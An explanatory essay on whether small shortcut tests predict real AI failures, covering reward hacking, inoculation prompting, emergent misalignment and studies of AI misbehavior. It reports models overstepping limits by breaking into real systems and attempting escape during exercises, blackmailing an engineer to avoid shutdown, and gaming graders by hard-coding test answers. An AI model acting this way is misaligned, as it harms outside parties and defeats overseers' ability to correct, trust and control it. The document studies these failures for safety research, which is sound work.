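In the text experiments, researchers knew the shortcut because they had planted it. When a chatbot flatters its users or a coding agent attacks the wrong company, someone has to work out the cause afterward. The cause affects whether a shortcut benchmark could have predicted the failure. For example, if training rewarded the bad behavior, a method that chooses between two equally rewarded rules won't help.

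### Wrong goal, faulty reward or mistaken belief?

A language model that does harm competently may have learned a proxy goal, or its developers may have rewarded the harmful behavior. The model may also be wrong about its situation and treat a real server as part of an exercise.

Developers can look for a faulty reward in their training records, and they can test for a mistaken belief by correcting it and seeing whether the behavior stops. Both checks are harder to interpret for a language model than for the CoinRun agent. A language model is trained first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to earn rewards in many environments, some of them flawed. The formal definition has one training reward and one intended goal, so it leaves unclear what to call a habit that forms in one stage of training and persists through the next.

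Sycophancy, which includes both flattery and agreement with false claims, can have different causes in a constructed test and in real use. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, testing before release missed the problem, and only users' reports revealed it. If the reward includes users' approval and users approve of flattery, then training rewards flattery, and the fault is in the reward.

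Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a small test of sycophancy that comes from ambiguous training data rather than from feedback that rewards flattery. They fine-tuned a model on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model praises the user and confirms the answer. The user is always right, so the intended rule ("agree when the user is right") and the shortcut ("agree with the user") are completely correlated in the training data, as in CoinRun. A method could pass this test by finding the intended rule and still fail in a product whose feedback keeps rewarding flattery.

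### Cheating and reward-seeking

A coding agent that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers is *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in how training measures success. This counts as a faulty reward under Langosco and colleagues' criterion, because the agent scores high on its training reward. The agent may have learned a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or it may have learned to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The second would be a proxy goal that matches the designers' intentions only where the grader does.

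Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second possibility *reward-seeking* and compare it to the CoinRun agent's running to the right. To measure it, they make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. They then calculate

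grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite.

As a hypothetical example, if the first copy used the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that obeyed the leadership would have a negative gap. Without the opposing authority, a model might follow the grader's taste simply because it assumes the user shares it.

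The gap grew during reinforcement learning in a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Late in training, the model's behavior on two tests of honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training. The method also gave sensible results on models with a known history. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

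If the training grader was right, reward-seeking is goal misgeneralization, because the model would depart from the intended behavior only where nobody is grading or the grading changes. If the grader was flawed, the model has a reward misspecification problem as well. Either way, test results become weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. A reward-seeking model may score well on an alignment test because it recognizes what the test rewards, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score then no longer separates aligned models from ones that will generalize poorly.

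### The 2026 break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on a fictional company's machine. Each was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated third party's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried and failed to abort the task, and then broke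 into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases and described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, meaning reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

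Anthropic mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. It trusts that evidence, and the models' answers to follow-up questions, more than its experiments, but the experiments test more directly whether a belief caused the behavior. For the first three incidents, the researchers replayed the transcript from a chosen point, edited what the model saw or how its reasoning began, and counted how often the model still went ahead. So far, they have assessed the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 only from the model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions.

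| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by stating the situation was real | Stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
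| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Engaged the real system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | Engaged it in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged it |

The mistaken assumption that the attack was authorized explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. It correctly identified the company as real, and it mostly stopped when evidence contradicted the assumption. It was also careless, since it questioned its authorization in only 1.5 percent of replays. When researchers asked who had given permission for an attack on a real company, it answered every time that it had no permission.

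Mythos 5 is a harder case. Strong evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote about it but not what the model did, which a simple mistake wouldn't explain. But telling the model outright that the host was real did stop the upload, which doesn't fit complete indifference to real harm. The model could also interpret the evidence when nothing was at stake. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labeled it that way in about 1 percent of its actions.

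Part of the failure looks like an ordinary shortcut in what the model believed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the model was usually right during training to conclude that it was in one. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models toward that conclusion whenever they are uncertain, but has not tested this explanation directly. If so, the correlation between realistic-looking websites and simulations worked like the coin's fixed position in CoinRun, except that it taught the model a false belief about its situation instead of a wrong goal.

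Whether the models also had the wrong goal depends on how we describe the intended goal. If it was to find the flag, the models pursued it throughout, and Anthropic found no sign of any other aim. If it was to find the flag without harming outsiders, they pursued a proxy that worked just as well in a closed exercise. The second description seems closer to what any developer would want, but the instructions did not include that condition or specify which systems were in scope.

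The evidence about the training reward is also mixed. In some flawed training tasks the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or invented data on the grounds that the website was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes and became rarer during training, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The setup error can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

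### Inoculation prompting on small tests

*Inoculation prompting* is the best available example of a method that researchers have tried both on constructed shortcuts and in realistic reinforcement learning. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, and leave it out when people use the model.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), proposes an explanation. Training changes a model more when the model gives the training examples a low probability. For example (with invented numbers), if a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the training loss for that answer is −log 0.01, or 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.1, and there is little pressure for the model to learn to answer in Spanish without the instruction.

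Tan and colleagues tested this with two perfectly correlated features. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering. Adding one sentence to the prompts could therefore change which feature the model learned, although the Spanish instruction also made it learn capitals less well.

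Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on a standard kind of shortcut dataset, in which the model rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. Like group DRO, inoculation prompting requires someone to know the shortcut, but that person can describe it in a prompt instead of labeling every example.

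The same team fine-tuned a small model entirely on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

The results on sycophancy were less stable. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* later rebuilt the divisor task to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user. The new version required models to reject the false answer and give the right one, whereas on the earlier test they could get a good sycophancy score just by agreeing less often.

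Wichers and colleagues use little compute to forecast which prompt will work. Before training, they measure how strongly each prompt brings out the unwanted behavior. This measure's correlation with later success was highest, at 0.90, on the restaurant reviews, which are a constructed shortcut dataset. It was only 0.57 to 0.69 in three other settings. In a fifth, no prompt brought out any cheating, so the measure could not predict which prompt would work.

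### Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning

The more realistic studies mostly measure a different outcome, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts misbehaving much more widely. In the original example, by Betley and colleagues, models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Reward hacking can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly once models began to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

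Inoculation prompting largely prevented this. In that study, models whose training prompts presented hacking as acceptable had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to instill the same idea without a prompt, by training a model on documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model adopted the belief and maintained it under adversarial questioning, but according to the paper's subtitle, this did not inoculate it.

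Inoculation prompting has also been used beyond research models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used it in production reinforcement learning. The method was therefore useful enough for a developer to adopt in real training soon after the small tests appeared.

Two more studies give a rough idea of how large the effect is. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a small reinforcement learning task in which a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* measures emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

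| Study | What researchers measured | Result after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Accuracy with the ambiance shortcut reversed | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* | Emergent misalignment | 0.2–0.3%, down from 6.6–7.3% |
| *Countdown-Code* | Cheating on the puzzle | Near 100% with the prompt, almost none without it |
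| *Shallow Beliefs* | Misalignment after learning to reward hack | Close to that of models that never hacked |

These effects are all large and in the same direction, so the small tests correctly suggested that the method was worth trying in reinforcement learning. The comparison is otherwise loose, partly because the restaurant reviews measure reliance on a shortcut, while two of the other studies measure how far bad behavior spreads. The puzzle result also shows that inoculation doesn't repair a faulty reward, because the models kept cheating in nearly every training attempt. The studies don't compare inoculation with the same alternatives, so they can't show whether the small tests would have ranked it correctly.

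Some of the measured benefit of inoculation prompting may come from changing the prompt between training and testing, whatever the training prompt says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model trained with any fixed prompt may express what it learned less often when that prompt is absent. Irrelevant prompts did much worse than inoculation prompts in experiments by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, so the meaning of the instruction accounts for much of the effect. But a method that only ties a behavior to a prompt would still look better than it is when tested without that prompt.

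### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for this problem by adding reminders of the training data to ordinary test questions. They began with a simpler remedy than inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the bad training data. One dataset combined poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. A GPT-4o model trained on it never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but did so 4.3 percent of the time when the question specified the maritime industry.

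The contrast was greater with insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In the second test, the model was told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples.

| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | Questions with a coding format |
|---|---|---|
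| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations produced the same pattern, as did inoculation prompting. An inoculated model behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when it received the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt of similar form, or one with the opposite meaning. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have concluded that all three remedies had worked.

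Training conditions closer to reinforcement learning reduced the problem without removing it. Misaligned answers returned less often when the model trained on its own responses or on examples that included reasoning. In this respect, the small fine-tuning tests may have made inoculation look worse than it would be in a production system, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning directly. Gautam and Shah (2026) report that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, takes little compute and reduces the misalignment that inoculation leaves behind.

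### Training on the test

Developers can also ruin a test's predictive value by training on cases that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some Claude models blackmailed the engineer.

This is a plausible case of goal misgeneralization. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior and concluded that it largely hadn't. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, and it didn't carry over to an agent that had them. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in such stories. In a related dilemma, misbehavior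 was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. One objection is that the model had kept an old habit and never learned a proxy goal. The scenario is also a poor guide to how often this happens. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to provide results vivid enough to describe to policymakers.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. They then used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving that way. Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

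| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last two models score the same on this test. But on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best, ahead of the models trained on dilemmas like the test's. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such dilemmas could lower the test's misbehavior rate without reducing misalignment on held-out audits. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus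 4.5.

The dilemmas were informative about Claude Sonnet 4 because nobody had trained it on them. Once training includes close copies, a model can raise its score by learning what to do in that kind of story, and the score no longer predicts much about its behavior in other situations. The same applies to Waterbirds if researchers keep adjusting methods until they do well on it. Scores also can't be used to rank two models if only one has trained on similar cases, because they don't measure the same thing for both.

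Training on documents also generalized. Anthropic generated fictional stories about AIs that behave well and texts about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories did not target blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining the reasons for good behavior helps more than examples alone. The quality of the explanations also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehavior rose from 1 to 19 percent.

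The audits are also simulations, so these results show that some training carries over from one constructed test to another. The team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company.

### Checking tests against real use

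Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the break-ins. They had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had early training tasks that rewarded the model for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it, and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

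After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them in tests. The table shows results for two of these tests. One measured the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a security exercise, and the other measured the share in which it tried to break out of its permitted environment during other technical work.

| Model | Harmful action in a security exercise | Attempted escape in other work |
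|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does badly on both tests, which fits its role in the worst incident. Otherwise the tests rank the models differently, and the rank correlation across all eight is zero. Several scores in the first column are too close for their order to mean much, and Anthropic has reservations about using the tests to rank its models precisely. Still, the safest model is Sonnet 5 in one column and Mythos 5.1 in the other, even though the same company built both tests in response to the same events.

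The simulations also don't show how often a model would mistake real use for a simulation, and better scoring wouldn't fix that. In the security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded, correctly, that the setting was fake in some way. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations would be fairly harmless if it could reliably recognize them, but the real incidents showed that it can't.

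Researchers can at least measure how realistic a test is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real coding work within the UK AI Security Institute, shows a model one real transcript and one from a test, and has the model identify the test. It also points out that if a task itself looks artificial, a model may suspect a test in real use too, so its behavior in the test could still be representative. That is roughly what happened in the break-ins. But the comparison measures only realism, and a model could find a test convincing and still behave differently in situations the test didn't cover.

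The software around a model can also change the result. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same supporting software raised one model to the top score on one measure but left another model's score unchanged. Testing two models without that software would therefore not show which is better with it.

Some small tests anticipated later findings. In an early controlled study of reward tampering, Anthropic investigated how exploiting small flaws in a task could develop into more serious misbehavior. A much larger model later showed a similar progression. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then put it in a simulation based on a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of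 the eight production models ever did.

Conditional misalignment also appeared first in a small test. The original work on emergent misalignment included a model, trained on sequences of numbers, that misbehaved only when a question resembled its training data. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues later found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had further training on human feedback. In both examples, the small test correctly identified a kind of failure to look for but did not show how common it would be. People also noticed these successes in hindsight. Estimating how often small tests give a correct warning would require counting the warnings that turned out to be wrong, too.
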